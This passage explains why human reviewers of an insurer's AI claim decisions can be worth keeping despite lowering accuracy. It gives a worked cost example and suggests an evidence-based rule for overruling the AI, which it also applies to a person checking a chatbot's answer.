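A reviewer can also be worth keeping even if they lower accuracy, because some errors cost far more than others. Suppose an insurer's AI settles 10,000 claims and makes 100 mistakes, five of which would cost $50,000 each and the rest $100 each. A reviewer who catches those five but introduces 200 new $100 mistakes would lower accuracy from 99% to about 97% and still save the insurer $230,000.

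The insurer could improve results further by letting reviewers overrule the AI only when they can point to a document that contradicts its answer. Reviewers would still correct nearly all the errors they can demonstrate, but they could no longer act on most of their mistaken hunches. Ben could adopt the same rule at home. When the chatbot's renewal date looks wrong to him, he would not replace it with the date he remembers until he had found the insurer's letter.
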